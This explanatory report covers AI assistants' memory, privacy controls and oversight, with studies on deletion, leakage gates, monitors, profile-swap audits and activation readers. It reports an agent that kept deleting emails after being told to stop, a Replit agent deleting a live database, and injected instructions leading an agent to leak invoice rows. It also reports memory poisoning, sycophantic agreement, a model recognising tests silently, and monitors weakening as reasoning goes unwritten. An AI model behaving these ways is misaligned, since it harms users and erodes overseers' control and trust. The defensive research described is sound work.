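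They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions and the user has to follow a long plan as it unfolds. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents improve. Their direct evidence is weaker than their argument. It includes people's own reports of losing focus, and an early study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, which is a different task from supervising an agent.

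The experiment with the dangerous commands supports the claim that attention declines within a session, though Anthropic doesn't say whether it timed the commands at random. None of these studies tracked how well the same people supervised over months, so a lasting loss of skill is plausible but unproven.

The evidence for the optimistic view has a different gap, because interruptions show that people are still watching but not that they catch harmful actions. People most often interrupted Claude Code to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because it was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Programmers can see these problems as they happen, and they can often test the finished code. Ana would see no comparable sign of a problem in a slightly biased answer about a loan. If her assistant mentioned her diabetes in an email to her landlord, interrupting it after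 the email was sent would be too late. Even a visible mistake can be hard to stop. Yan recounts that an agent started deleting a safety researcher's emails after she had told it to confirm before acting, and carried on when she told it to stop.

Interrupting an assistant therefore works best as oversight when its mistakes are visible and easy to reverse. Manipulation and leaks are often hard to notice and hard to reverse, so the coding data give little reason to expect users to catch them.

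The loss of skill may also be narrower with a personal assistant than in a factory. Ana will still know who is coming to dinner even if the assistant books every restaurant. But if it pays her bills and summarises her statements, she could more easily lose track of her finances, which would make her worse at spotting bad advice about a loan.

Careless approvals can also affect what the assistant does next. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect tiredness or a deadline rather than a preference, so software shouldn't treat them as permission to stop asking. Otherwise, after a few careless clicks on a busy evening, Ana's assistant could record that she doesn't mind it sending messages for her. Mitchell and colleagues add that training on such approvals could teach a system to write confident summaries and simplified plans that people approve without much thought.

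## Controls on what an assistant remembers and uses

Limiting the personal information an assistant can use is another way to protect people who can't check its every action. A control can act before the assistant saves a fact, while the fact is in storage, when the assistant selects it for a reply, or when the assistant sends something to another person. Controls also differ in whether they depend on the user noticing a problem each time.

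### Rewording a message before sending it

Dash and colleagues built a tool called Attribution Shield alongside their audit of ChatGPT's memory. It is meant to warn users what a message could add to that memory. It then suggests a version that doesn't tie the subject to them. For example, "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?"

The researchers report that more than 94% of the reworded questions prevent attribution to the user. They tested this on about 36 real messages that had led ChatGPT to save a memory. They showed GPT-4o each original beside its reworded version and asked which attributed less to the user personally. GPT-4o chose the reworded message in 94.4% of pairs for one version of the tool and in every pair for another. Two of the researchers judged the pairs themselves and reached similar results.

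A reworded question could win this comparison and still reveal a lot. Someone who asks how to quit cannabis, and then how to sleep during withdrawal, gives a fairly clear picture of their situation. The researchers also didn't send the reworded questions to an account with memory switched on, so the 94% doesn't show what ChatGPT would have saved.

The two researchers considered the answers just as useful after rewording for 87% to 91% of the questions. But Ana would have to ask for "lunches suitable for type 2 diabetes" every time, and memory was supposed to save her that effort. She would also have to read and accept a suggestion for each message. The tool has to process her original wording, so unless it runs on her own device, whoever operates it also receives her private information.

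### Standing rules about what to save

A rule that applies to every conversation needs less attention from users. It also covers memories they did not request, which made up 95% of the 7,051 ChatGPT memory updates in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026).

*HEAMS* (Goel, Lavoie and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests by the Canadian research institute Mila for memory systems, examined rules that users state in their own words, such as "Do not retain the user's health information." A language model checked each incoming fact against the rule before the system saved it. The researchers paired each of 96 short facts with 12 rules, each banning one category. The system should discard the fact in 96 of these pairs and keep it in the other 1,056.

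With the check, the system could still retrieve at most 15 of the 96 banned facts. But it also lost 164 of the 1,056 permitted facts, all of which it could retrieve without the check. The user only has to write the rule once, but gets no sign when the software discards something they wanted to keep.

Real messages would probably be harder for the HEAMS check than the test facts, each of which was one sentence about one subject. Ana's request for recipes mentions both her cooking and her diabetes, but the check can only keep or discard a whole entry.

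Rules also miss anything their writers didn't think to include. Anthropic's list of sensitive topics, for example, doesn't mention debt. Of the five assistants Jarin and colleagues tested, Claude saved the fewest personal details from ordinary conversations, but it saved every financial one.

### What the memory page leaves out

Users can correct an entry only if they can find it. In June and July 2026, Jarin and colleagues checked how much of each assistant's memory users could see. They used accounts that had received the study's 83 personal details in ordinary conversations. They deleted the chats, left the memory in place and looked for the details in three ways.

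| Assistant | Shown on the memory page | Recalled when asked what it remembers | Recalled when asked about each detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 39.8% | 31.3% | 71.1% |
| Replika | 38.6% | 42.2% | 48.2% |
| Copilot | None | 18.1% | 34.9% |
| Gemini | None | 16.9% | 30.1% |
| Claude | 25.3% | 6.0% | 25.3% |

ChatGPT could recall about 1.8 times as many details as its memory page showed. OpenAI warns that its summary is incomplete, but few users would guess how large the difference is. Claude's page showed as many details as the assistant could recall. Google had not yet introduced Gemini's summary page.

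Some of the extra answers may have come from deleted chats that the companies hadn't finished removing, rather than from hidden memory entries. Either way, the page didn't show everything the assistant could use.

Asking the assistant what it remembers is not a reliable substitute for reading its memory page. For ChatGPT and Claude, a general question revealed less than the page did, and few users would ask about 83 details one by one, as a researcher might. HEAMS also tested whether agents could report what five memory systems held on a given subject, including where each fact came from and whether it was still current. Average scores ranged from 65.9% to 84.0%.

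*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of assistants with lasting memory, finds that public controls usually only let users edit memory or switch it off, and rarely show where a derived memory came from. Even with a complete list of memories, Ana couldn't tell whether the line "Ana is careful with money" came from her debt or from a request for cheap recipes. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) argues that regulators should also stop companies from hiding memory controls deep in a settings menu.

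### Deleting a fact that exists in several places

Suppose Ana wants ChatGPT to forget that she is in debt. According to OpenAI, the option "Don't mention this again" makes the assistant refer to the debt less but deletes nothing. To remove the fact, she has to delete the memory and the chat where she first mentioned it, and find any other chats, uploaded files or connected apps that contain it. If she deletes only the chat, a separate saved memory can remain. If she turns memory off and later back on, ChatGPT may create new memories from the chats still in her history.

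*What should AI forget?* (2026) notes that people often misunderstand what deleting data does, and that current controls make them fix an assistant's memory one entry at a time.

Jarin and colleagues tested full deletion by removing both the chats and the memory, waiting 48 hours, and asking about the details again. In the accounts built from ordinary conversations, ChatGPT still gave the right detail in 26.7% of its answers to direct questions, compared with 35.0% when the researchers deleted only the chats. It recalled details that would be hard to guess, including one invented person's bowel disease and a detail about a work visa. Gemini's rate fell from 10.3% to zero and Claude's from 10.1% to 0.6%.

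Copilot's results suggest that the delay matters. Its rate barely changed in those accounts, from 24.8% to 23.8%, but fell from 33.3% to 1.9% in accounts where the details had come from pasted documents. Deletion may sometimes take longer than two days, and OpenAI allows up to 30 days for some remembered information. The test shows that deletion isn't always prompt, but it can't show whether the data would still be there a month later.

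Asking an agent in ordinary language to forget something usually failed in HEAMS. The best of five memory systems complied 47% of the time, the next best 19%, and the other three never. HEAMS counted a success only if the agent had known the fact beforehand. Some systems can delete in ways the test didn't use. Mem0, for example, can remove a record by its ID. The best system only hides a forgotten entry from searches and keeps a copy in its log.

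Changing a fact was harder still, and no system succeeded more than 4% of the time. The test was demanding because the agent had to answer correctly about other facts that depended on the changed one. For instance, if Ana changes jobs, her route to work changes too.

### Temporary chats and separate projects

A temporary chat in ChatGPT doesn't create or update memories, but it can use existing ones unless the user chooses the unpersonalised option before the conversation starts. If the user saves the chat, it becomes an ordinary chat and can create or update memories.

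An unpersonalised chat suits a single sensitive question, as long as the user recognises in advance that it is sensitive. The model can still guess the user's age or health from the conversation, and it won't take a nut allergy into account.

Projects with their own memory require less vigilance from users. Once a user sets up a ChatGPT project with project-only memory, its chats can't refer to conversations outside it, and outside chats can't refer to those inside. Participants in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) wanted to use some memories for a task and leave others out, which these projects partly allow. The drawback is that information from one project may matter in another. If Ana mentions her diabetes only in a cooking project, the assistant can't use that information when it plans her holiday in a different project.

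### Grouping memories by area of life

Software can do some of this sorting. The simplest method changes only the layout of the profile. In August 2026, Hannoon and colleagues had a language model sort each user's memories under headings such as health, finance and employment, then gave the assistant the whole list. The headings made it easier to see which facts belonged together.

They tested seven models on PersistBench, whose questions are chosen to make models misuse memories.

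| How the model receives the memories | Change in leakage between areas of life |
|---|---|
| Eleven fixed headings | −5.7 points |
| Fixed headings, plus new ones when needed | −8.8 points |
| Headings with subheadings | −4.2 points |

Leakage averaged 56.2% with a plain list, and most of it remained even with the best layout. That layout also slightly reduced failures to use helpful memories, from 23.3% to 20.7%. As in the original PersistBench tests, supplying only memories that closely resembled the question reduced leakage further but lost much more of the useful personalisation.

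Headings worked best when each memory clearly belonged to one area. They hardly affected sycophancy, which stayed at about 95%. If Ana's belief about natural foods is filed under "Health" and she asks a health question, the heading only confirms that the belief is relevant.

### Passing on only what the task needs

A stricter method withholds memories from the assistant unless the task requires them. HEAMS tested this with 729 invented writing tasks, made up of 500 emails and 229 chat messages. Each task came with personal details already labelled as appropriate (2,110 in total) or inappropriate (1,914) to share with the recipient.

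The software first retrieved memories related to the task. A language model acting as a gate then checked each one and passed on sensitive information only if the task clearly needed it. If the need was unclear, it withheld the memory. GPT-5.6-luna wrote the message using the remaining memories, and a smaller model judged whether the message was helpful and whether it leaked anything.

| Memory system | Messages with a leak | Helpful messages | Helpful messages with no leak |
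|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 2.9% | 33.9% | 33.2% |
| All stored text supplied | 69.0% | 94.7% | 29.1% |
| Mem0 | 68.9% | 76.7% | 22.8% |
| Letta | 62.3% | 76.3% | 23.2% |
| HippoRAG 2 | 71.7% | 94.8% | 26.8% |
| MilaMem | 57.6% | 74.9% | 30.9% |
| MilaMem with the gate | 31.8% | 70.1% | 46.0% |

The gate reduced the number of messages with a leak by about 188 and the number of helpful messages by about 35. The share of inappropriate details that reached the recipient fell from 35.3% to 16.7%, and the share of appropriate ones fell from 63.1% to 57.5%. That is a good trade-off for most personal correspondence, and the gate requires no action from the user.

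The last column also shows that, without a gate, every memory system produced fewer messages that were both helpful and free of leaks than an assistant with no memory did. Even with the gate, about a third of the helpful messages leaked something.

Goel and colleagues built both MilaMem and the gate, and tested the gate only on MilaMem. MilaMem already leaked less than the other memory systems, partly because its messages included fewer personal details of any kind. The gate is designed to fit around any memory system, but its effect on one that retrieves more, such as HippoRAG 2, is unknown. The researchers ran each configuration once and didn't compare the AI judge's scores with people's. They took the labels for what was appropriate from an earlier synthetic dataset without checking them.

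Similar checks helped against memory poisoning. When the researchers planted misleading entries in MilaMem, the agent avoided following them in 40.0% of 360 attacks. A check before saving raised this to 85.0%, a check before recall to 82.2%, and both together to 88.6%. Even with both checks, the agent followed the planted entries in about 11% of attacks, which would matter to a user if the entry recommended a bad lender.

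All these checks rely on a language model's judgement of what is sensitive, necessary or suspicious. The writing tasks involved only messages to other people, so they don't show whether a gate would stop a profile from making advice to the user more flattering or too narrow.

### Access rules based on who will see the result

Ordinary software can enforce a stricter limit without asking a model to judge anything. Liu (2026), in *Authorization Before Context*, proposes that each memory carry a list of the people who were present when the assistant learned it. Before the model receives any memories, the software compares that list with the people in the current conversation. It supplies a memory only if

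V ⊆ A,

where V is the set of people who will see the current conversation and A is the set who were present originally. The symbol means that everyone in V must also be in A.

Suppose Ana tells her assistant about her debt in private, and later agrees on a dinner budget in a group chat with Ben and Carla. If the assistant then writes to Ben, it can use the budget, because Ben was in that chat, but not the debt. If the software can't tell who is in a conversation, it supplies only public information.

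The model never receives the forbidden fact, so no request can extract it. An attack like UMPeek couldn't infer it from the agent's choices, because the fact doesn't affect them. A planted entry can't reach people outside its original audience, but it can still mislead those inside, including the user.

Liu found no forbidden facts in the model's context across 79 invented scenarios. That result follows from the rule, so it mainly confirms that the software applied the rule correctly. A September follow-up, *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory*, extends the rule to summaries. If a summary combines facts with different audiences, only people who belong to all of them may see it. Across 10,000 computer-generated histories, none of the 200,000 contexts assembled under the rule contained a forbidden item, while 82% of those assembled by ordinary retrieval did. The rule also improved retrieval, because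 forbidden items no longer took up places that useful ones could fill.

The rule causes problems when an assistant has to share something. If Ana told it about her diet in private, the assistant can't mention that in a message to a restaurant. The follow-up lets users grant a particular audience access to a particular memory, but Ana has to decide on each grant. The rule also depends on identifying people correctly, and it doesn't distinguish between purposes, so a manager who heard about an illness in one conversation may see it mentioned in any other.

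When Ana talks to her assistant alone, every memory is available. The rule therefore does nothing about sycophancy or manipulation.

### Keeping data out of the provider's reach

The controls described so far mostly still let the provider read what it stores. Two technical designs can limit that. The first runs the model and its memory on the user's own phone or computer, so conversations needn't leave the device. The second runs them on a sealed server, whose hardware keeps data encrypted even during processing and prevents the operator from inspecting it. The user's device can check which software the server is running before it sends anything.

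Jarin and colleagues suggest keeping sensitive memories on the user's device. If such designs work as intended, company staff can't read the protected conversations, and the company can't train on them or hand over their contents. The user doesn't have to keep checking, but must trust the hardware and whoever verifies the software. A phone can run only fairly small models. Anything the assistant sends to a website or another person also still leaves the protected system.

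Neither design limits manipulation by the assistant. A model trained to flatter susceptible users would behave the same way on Ana's phone, with the same profile in its context window. The manipulation might be harder to catch, because the provider could no longer sample conversations or compare how the assistant treats different people. Someone would therefore have to look for it in other ways, such as testing the model with invented users.

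### Which inferences people accept

People may not want every inference blocked. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (May 2026) showed 18 regular ChatGPT users in the United States what a model could infer from their own chat histories. Participants rated 215 inferences, about 12 each, and could trace each one to the messages behind it.

Most of the 18 people reacted with interest rather than alarm. Their average comfort was 4.0 out of 5, and they rated 77% of the inferences as accurate. But 14 of them were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Comfort was lowest, at 1.74, for the 23 inferences that people found both intrusive and surprising. Even among the 166 accurate inferences, people thought 23 were not useful for the system to have.

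How comfortable people were depended more on who would use the inference than on anything else the study measured about access. Average comfort was 3.75 when the AI company used it to improve conversations, 2.58 when advertisers used it to choose ads, and 2.34 when outside tools used it to act for the user. Each rating combines a recipient with a purpose, so we can't tell whether people minded the recipient or the purpose. People were also less willing to share inferences about their relationships than about their interests.

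Participants wanted to correct wrong inferences, keep some accurate ones private, and let others expire once a task was over. One objected that the system had treated a single request as a lasting habit. Some wanted to approve each action involving outside tools. One said, "I would want to validate at least initially."

The participants were few and familiar with AI, and the inferences came from the researchers' software rather than from ChatGPT's user model. The results are better evidence of the distinctions people make than of how many people make them.

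Monteiro and colleagues recognise that offering all these controls for every inference would again create too many approval prompts. Defaults could reduce the number of decisions, for example by keeping inferences about relationships private unless the user chose otherwise. But opinions varied so much within each category that a fixed ban would also block inferences some users would welcome.

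## Checks that do not need a person to review every action

An assistant can misuse information even when every memory control works as intended. If Ana lets her assistant remember her debt so that it can help with her budget, it can also use that information to steer her towards an expensive loan. Catching this requires checking what the assistant does with the information. Software can do most of the checking, so people need to read only a small selection of chats, or just statistics about the chats.

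### Automated monitors

A monitor is a program, usually another language model, that checks an assistant's replies and actions and flags suspicious ones. Some monitors can also block an action before it happens.

In the earlier example, an assistant manipulates its user in 0.2% of chats. Suppose a monitor flags 90% of those chats and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

| | Chats | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
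| Manipulative | 2,000 | 1,800 |
| Harmless | 998,000 | 9,980 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 11,780 |

Only 1,800 of the 11,780 flags, about 15%, are real cases. The monitor wrongly flags one harmless chat in 100, but there are so many harmless chats that the false alarms outnumber the real cases.

Reading the 11,780 flagged chats is much better than reading chats at random, since a random sample of that size would contain only about 24 manipulative ones. At five minutes per chat, the review would take about 980 hours, or roughly half a year's work for one person. Nearly 10,000 of the flagged chats would be harmless.

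A second monitor with the same error rates could recheck the flagged chats. If its mistakes were unrelated to the first monitor's, the recheck would leave 1,620 real cases and about 100 false alarms, so 94% of the remaining flags would be real. Two monitors built on similar models would probably share many mistakes, so the gain would be smaller. Rare manipulation is also harder to find. If the assistant manipulated one user in 10,000, in 10% of that user's chats, only nine of a single monitor's roughly 10,000 flags would be real.

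The provider could also count flags per user. Suppose everyone has 100 chats, and the assistant manipulates 2% of users in a tenth of their chats. Those users would get about ten flags each, and everyone else would get one on average. About 85% of the users with five or more flags would have been manipulated. This assumes that false alarms fall on users at random, but a real monitor might keep flagging someone who writes about an unusual subject. The provider would also have to keep a count of each person's suspicious chats, which is sensitive information.

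Monitors work best when the rule is clear. In an example from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file and ask to send it to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient, so the request looks harmless. The researchers' monitor keeps its own record of what went into each file and checks it against the user's rule. It detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When it could also block actions, one agent's rate of forbidden actions fell from 43.3% to 5.0%, with a small loss of legitimate work.

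No rule against manipulation is as precise as "summary totals only", and the automated filter that Williams and colleagues tried missed subtler deception.

Monitors may also lose some of their evidence, since many rely on the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The British AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood and that some of the most useful ones could become less effective as AI develops.

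### Finding patterns without reading the chats

Clio, which Anthropic introduced in 2024, uses language models to classify conversations and shows researchers only statistics and summaries of groups of conversations. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used it to study 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for signs of disempowerment, which they define as having false beliefs about reality, making value judgements that aren't authentically one's own, or acting against one's own values. A chat seldom reveals what someone values, so they mainly measured the potential for disempowerment.

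A small model first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical work. Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on several scales and described the behaviour it found. Software then grouped similar descriptions, and a model summarised each group without quoting anyone's messages.

| What the classifier looked for | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort the user's view of reality | 0.076% |
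| Signs that the user had adopted a distorted view | 0.048% |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| A severely vulnerable user | About 0.3% |
| Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, in chats about relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
| The same, in chats about health and wellness | About 5% |
| The same, in chats about software development | Below 1% |

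Conversations with severe potential to distort the user's view of reality are rare, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of them. The most common cause was flattering agreement, such as when Claude answered "CONFIRMED" to people who believed that others were secretly watching them. Some users also had Claude write their romantic messages word for word, and a few later regretted sending messages it had drafted, saying things like "it wasn't me".

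The base-rate problem applies to these figures too. If the classifier wrongly rated one conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors would make up about two-thirds of the 0.076%. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so a classifier that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe". The initial filter also missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations.

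Privacy constraints limited the study to single conversations, so it couldn't detect an assistant that changes someone's opinion over months. It also didn't test whether Claude treated susceptible users differently from others who made the same request.

In spring 2026 Anthropic let three outside research groups study about 250,000 conversations each with the same tool, which it has renamed Anthropic Insights. Researchers write a question, Claude answers it for every conversation, and the researchers see only categories and percentages. A badly worded question can put conversations in misleading categories, and such errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the conversations. The groups therefore tried their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats. Some questions worked there but gave misleading results on Claude's data, because WildChat contains more casual and creative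 use.

One of the groups, from Stanford, found that in more than half of the conversations, people delegated consequential tasks, meaning those that affect others or are hard to undo. People were especially likely to do so when seeking professional guidance, particularly on legal or financial questions.

### Swapping the profile

A profile-swap audit sends the same request with different user profiles and compares the answers. This provides the comparison that users lack when they see only their own replies. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, define the quantity to measure. In simplified form, it is

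effect of the swap = average outcome with profile 1 − average outcome with profile 2,

where the simulated user behaves according to the same rules in both cases. The outcome could be how often the assistant recommends a certain lender.

Answers vary by chance, so auditors have to repeat each request. In the earlier example, an even-handed assistant mentioned a lender in 50% of its answers, and Ana's biased assistant did so in 60%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, auditors would need nearly 400 answers with each profile, while Ana gets only 12 a year.

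Personalisation is meant to produce some differences, so auditors also need a standard for judging them. A reasonable standard is that a difference is legitimate if the changed fact is relevant to the request and the new answer serves that user's interests. The table applies this standard to Ana.

| Profiles compared | Request | Change in the answer | Legitimate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| With and without diabetes | Plan my lunches | Different meals | Yes |
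| With and without debt | Write a birthday card | Mentions money | No, because the debt is irrelevant |
| Anxious and confident | Compare two loans | Gentler wording, same recommendation | Yes |
| Anxious and confident | Compare two loans | Recommends the more expensive loan | No, because the change harms the user |

This judgement is difficult for software. *ConMem* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks for a restaurant for a vegetarian colleague. The assistant records that the user is vegetarian, and weeks later it refuses to suggest a steakhouse for the user's own birthday. To catch such errors, the paper's system compares answers with and without a memory in three situations: where the memory should help, where it shouldn't matter, and where something has changed, such as who the meal is for. A language model then labels the memory's effect as useful, unnecessary,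 neutral or risky.

The system used these comparisons to decide which of 1,079 memories to keep, and its choices matched people's own decisions 75.2% of the time. Keeping every memory would have matched those decisions 72.2% of the time.

Auditors can avoid most of this difficulty by asking questions whose answers shouldn't depend on the user. In *The Personalization Trap*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models a test of emotional understanding, with questions such as how a man will probably feel about an unexpected promotion. They removed a question if at least a fifth of reviewers thought its answer might reasonably vary between groups of people. They then added profiles of privileged or disadvantaged users.

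Accuracy changed significantly for 11 of the 15 models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 90.9% without a profile, 80.1% with a privileged user's profile and 77.4% with a disadvantaged user's, so having any profile affected its accuracy much more than which profile it had. Six models did significantly better for privileged users, and one did better for disadvantaged users.

An audit needs an irrelevant profile for comparison as well as an empty one. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) uses an irrelevant profile in its audit of answers about US elections. Some requests come with a memory that the user is a Republican or a Democrat, and others with a memory that the user keeps a houseplant on their desk. If the houseplant memory changes the answers as much as the party memory does, the cause is probably the extra text rather than the user's politics.

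Results can also depend on how auditors convey the same fact about a user. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) compared answers for users aged 18 to 34 and users over 55 on questions from a forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. When the user stated their age, the average difference was 0.013 in one direction. When a human-written conversation history conveyed their age, the difference was 0.006 in the other direction. Both differences are statistically significant but tiny. A finding based on one way of describing users may therefore not apply to another, a problem that *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) also raises.

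Outside auditors have less control over commercial products. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) tried to set up ChatGPT accounts with opposing political views, but at first ChatGPT did not save any memories. Later, it took eight prompts to save a view on abortion but only one to save "I support DEI programs." Auditors also can't confirm what an account has stored, because the memory page may not list everything.

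Morosini and colleagues show how outsiders could run larger audits. They had AI agents operate 1,120 accounts on the social network X in November 2024. The agents played 14 personas, and accounts with the same persona differed only in the age, gender or location shown to X. Averaged over all personas, these details mostly had no clear effect on the posts X showed. But for individual personas, about twice as many effects were statistically significant as would be expected by chance, and they went in different directions. An average could likewise hide an assistant exploiting a few susceptible users, and auditors would miss this entirely if none of their invented profiles contained the detail that triggers it.

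### Reading the model's beliefs about the user

Auditors can also look for evidence in the model's activations, which might show that it represents a user as lonely or gullible even if its outputs never mention this. Anthropic trained Activation Oracles, which are decoders of the kind described earlier but with broader training, and tested them on four auditing tasks. In one, researchers had trained a model to give hints about a secret word without stating it, and the oracle had to name the word.

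The oracles matched or beat the best earlier method on three of the four tasks. They were trained only on the original model but could still interpret versions that researchers had trained further. This would help a company that often updates its assistant.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used two models. The first describes an activation in words, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from that description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the first model learns to include information that helps the second. Its descriptions revealed traits such as a user's gender or occupation when these could be inferred from the context.

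The researchers also used this method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. They found cases where it believed it was being tested but its output didn't mention this. This matters for profile-swap audits, because a model that recognises an invented user might treat that user better than a real one.

The main weakness of oracles is that they can report conclusions the model has not reached. In Anthropic's example, a model represents several clues that a user is Irish but has not inferred that the user is Irish. An oracle might make that inference itself and report it as the model's. Oracles also answer only the questions that auditors think to ask, and running them takes more compute than producing the activations they read.

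In December 2026 Lindsey reported that Anthropic runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Auditors can still use them to choose what to test. For example, if a tool indicates that the model represents a user as gullible, auditors can steer that representation and check whether the model's advice changes.

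### Prompts that state the consequences

When an agent does need a person's approval, a better prompt can help the person decide. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* tested four prompt designs on 80 unpaid volunteers. Each volunteer saw one design and judged 12 requests, half of which the user's instructions forbade.

The simplest prompt briefly described the next action. The second added the action's exact details, such as the file and recipient. The third also showed the user's original instructions and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but linked the relevant events and described their combined effect. In the invoice example, the volunteer read that the attachment contained raw invoice rows and that approval would send it to the auditor, but still had to decide whether that broke the rules.

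| Prompt | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Consequences stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the consequences reduced approvals of forbidden requests by an estimated 7.9 percentage points compared with the full log, after adjustment. This benefit is less certain, because the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. When a violation depended on a link across several steps, people approved 7 of 30 forbidden requests with either design.

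Even with the best prompt, people approved almost a quarter of the forbidden requests, although half of all requests were forbidden and each person had only 12 to judge. In ordinary use, forbidden requests are much rarer and people may stop reading carefully. Volunteers also saw correct statements of the consequences, whereas a real prompt would depend on a monitor that sometimes misses them.

Better prompts take about twice as long to answer as prompts with a brief description, so they are practical only if the agent asks less often. For Ana, a useful prompt might read, "This email tells your landlord that you have diabetes."

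### Spending limits and reversible actions

A fixed limit reduces the number of decisions people need to make. If ordinary software stops an agent from spending more than €50 a week, its spending mistakes can cost at most that much each week, however persuasive or wrong the model's output is. Similar limits on sharing could let the agent email only certain people, or prevent it from attaching medical documents.

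*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 agent products. It found that 16 let users limit what an agent can access, 15 use approval prompts and 14 let users write rules. It did not measure how much harm these controls prevent.

Limits tend to loosen over time, because each click on "always allow" gives the agent more access and the products have no systematic way to reduce it again. In July 2025 an agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database during a development task. Wang and colleagues attribute the deletion to settings that gave the agent more access than it needed. Limits on an agent's actions also do not prevent manipulative advice.

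Agents can also choose actions that users can undo. An agent could move files to a recycling bin instead of deleting them, book a refundable room, or hold an email for an hour before sending it. The user still has to notice a mistake in time to undo it.

### Training and written rules against manipulation

Developers can also train models not to misuse profiles. Fang and colleagues trained two small models on 500 general questions paired with irrelevant user profiles. The preferred answers were correct and unaffected by the profile. On the test of emotional understanding, the accuracy gap between privileged and disadvantaged users shrank from 5.5 points to 2.3 and reversed direction for one model, and shrank from 1.7 points to 0.4 for the other.

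The training therefore carried over to a different type of question. But both models became worse at following instructions, by 4.1 and 2.1 points. A model that learned to ignore profiles completely would also do well on this test, even though it would miss important details such as a nut allergy.

There is less reason to expect training against manipulation to work in every situation. Lindsey writes that alignment training, which aims to make models behave as intended, "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Ordinary safety training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in Williams and colleagues' experiments. Sharma and colleagues found that a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies sometimes preferred the reply with more potential to disempower the user.

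A written rule such as "never exploit a user's distress" has a similar weakness if the assistant has to apply it. Wang and colleagues note that products with rules in ordinary language usually rely on the model to interpret and follow them. If hidden instructions in a document can mislead the model, they may also lead it to ignore the rule. But a published rule gives people outside the company a specific promise to test. For example, auditors could send the assistant the same loan question from calm and distressed users and compare the recommendations.

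### Who can run each check

| Check | User | Provider | Outside auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated monitor | On their own chats or agent, if they have suitable software | Across all accounts | On test accounts or donated chats |
| Analysis of many chats | No | Yes | Only with the provider's help or donated chats |
| Profile swap | A rough version, with memory on and off | Yes, including with copies of real profiles | Yes, with invented users |
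| Reading activations | No | Yes | On openly available models, or with the provider's permission |
| Consequence prompts and limits | Can set limits and answer prompts | Designs and enforces them | Can test them on volunteers or test accounts |
| Training and written rules | Can write rules for their own assistant | Yes | Can test whether the model follows them |

Outside auditors can run profile swaps without permission, but they need the provider's help to study what happens to real users on a large scale. Anthropic's pilot shows how this can work. The contracts let the company review the results for privacy, accuracy, confidential information and details that could help people misuse Claude, but otherwise left the researchers free to publish unwelcome findings. Anthropic still chose the three groups and controlled the tool. It also altered or removed fewer than 5% of the categories in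 each study, mainly to avoid revealing how people had got around its safeguards.
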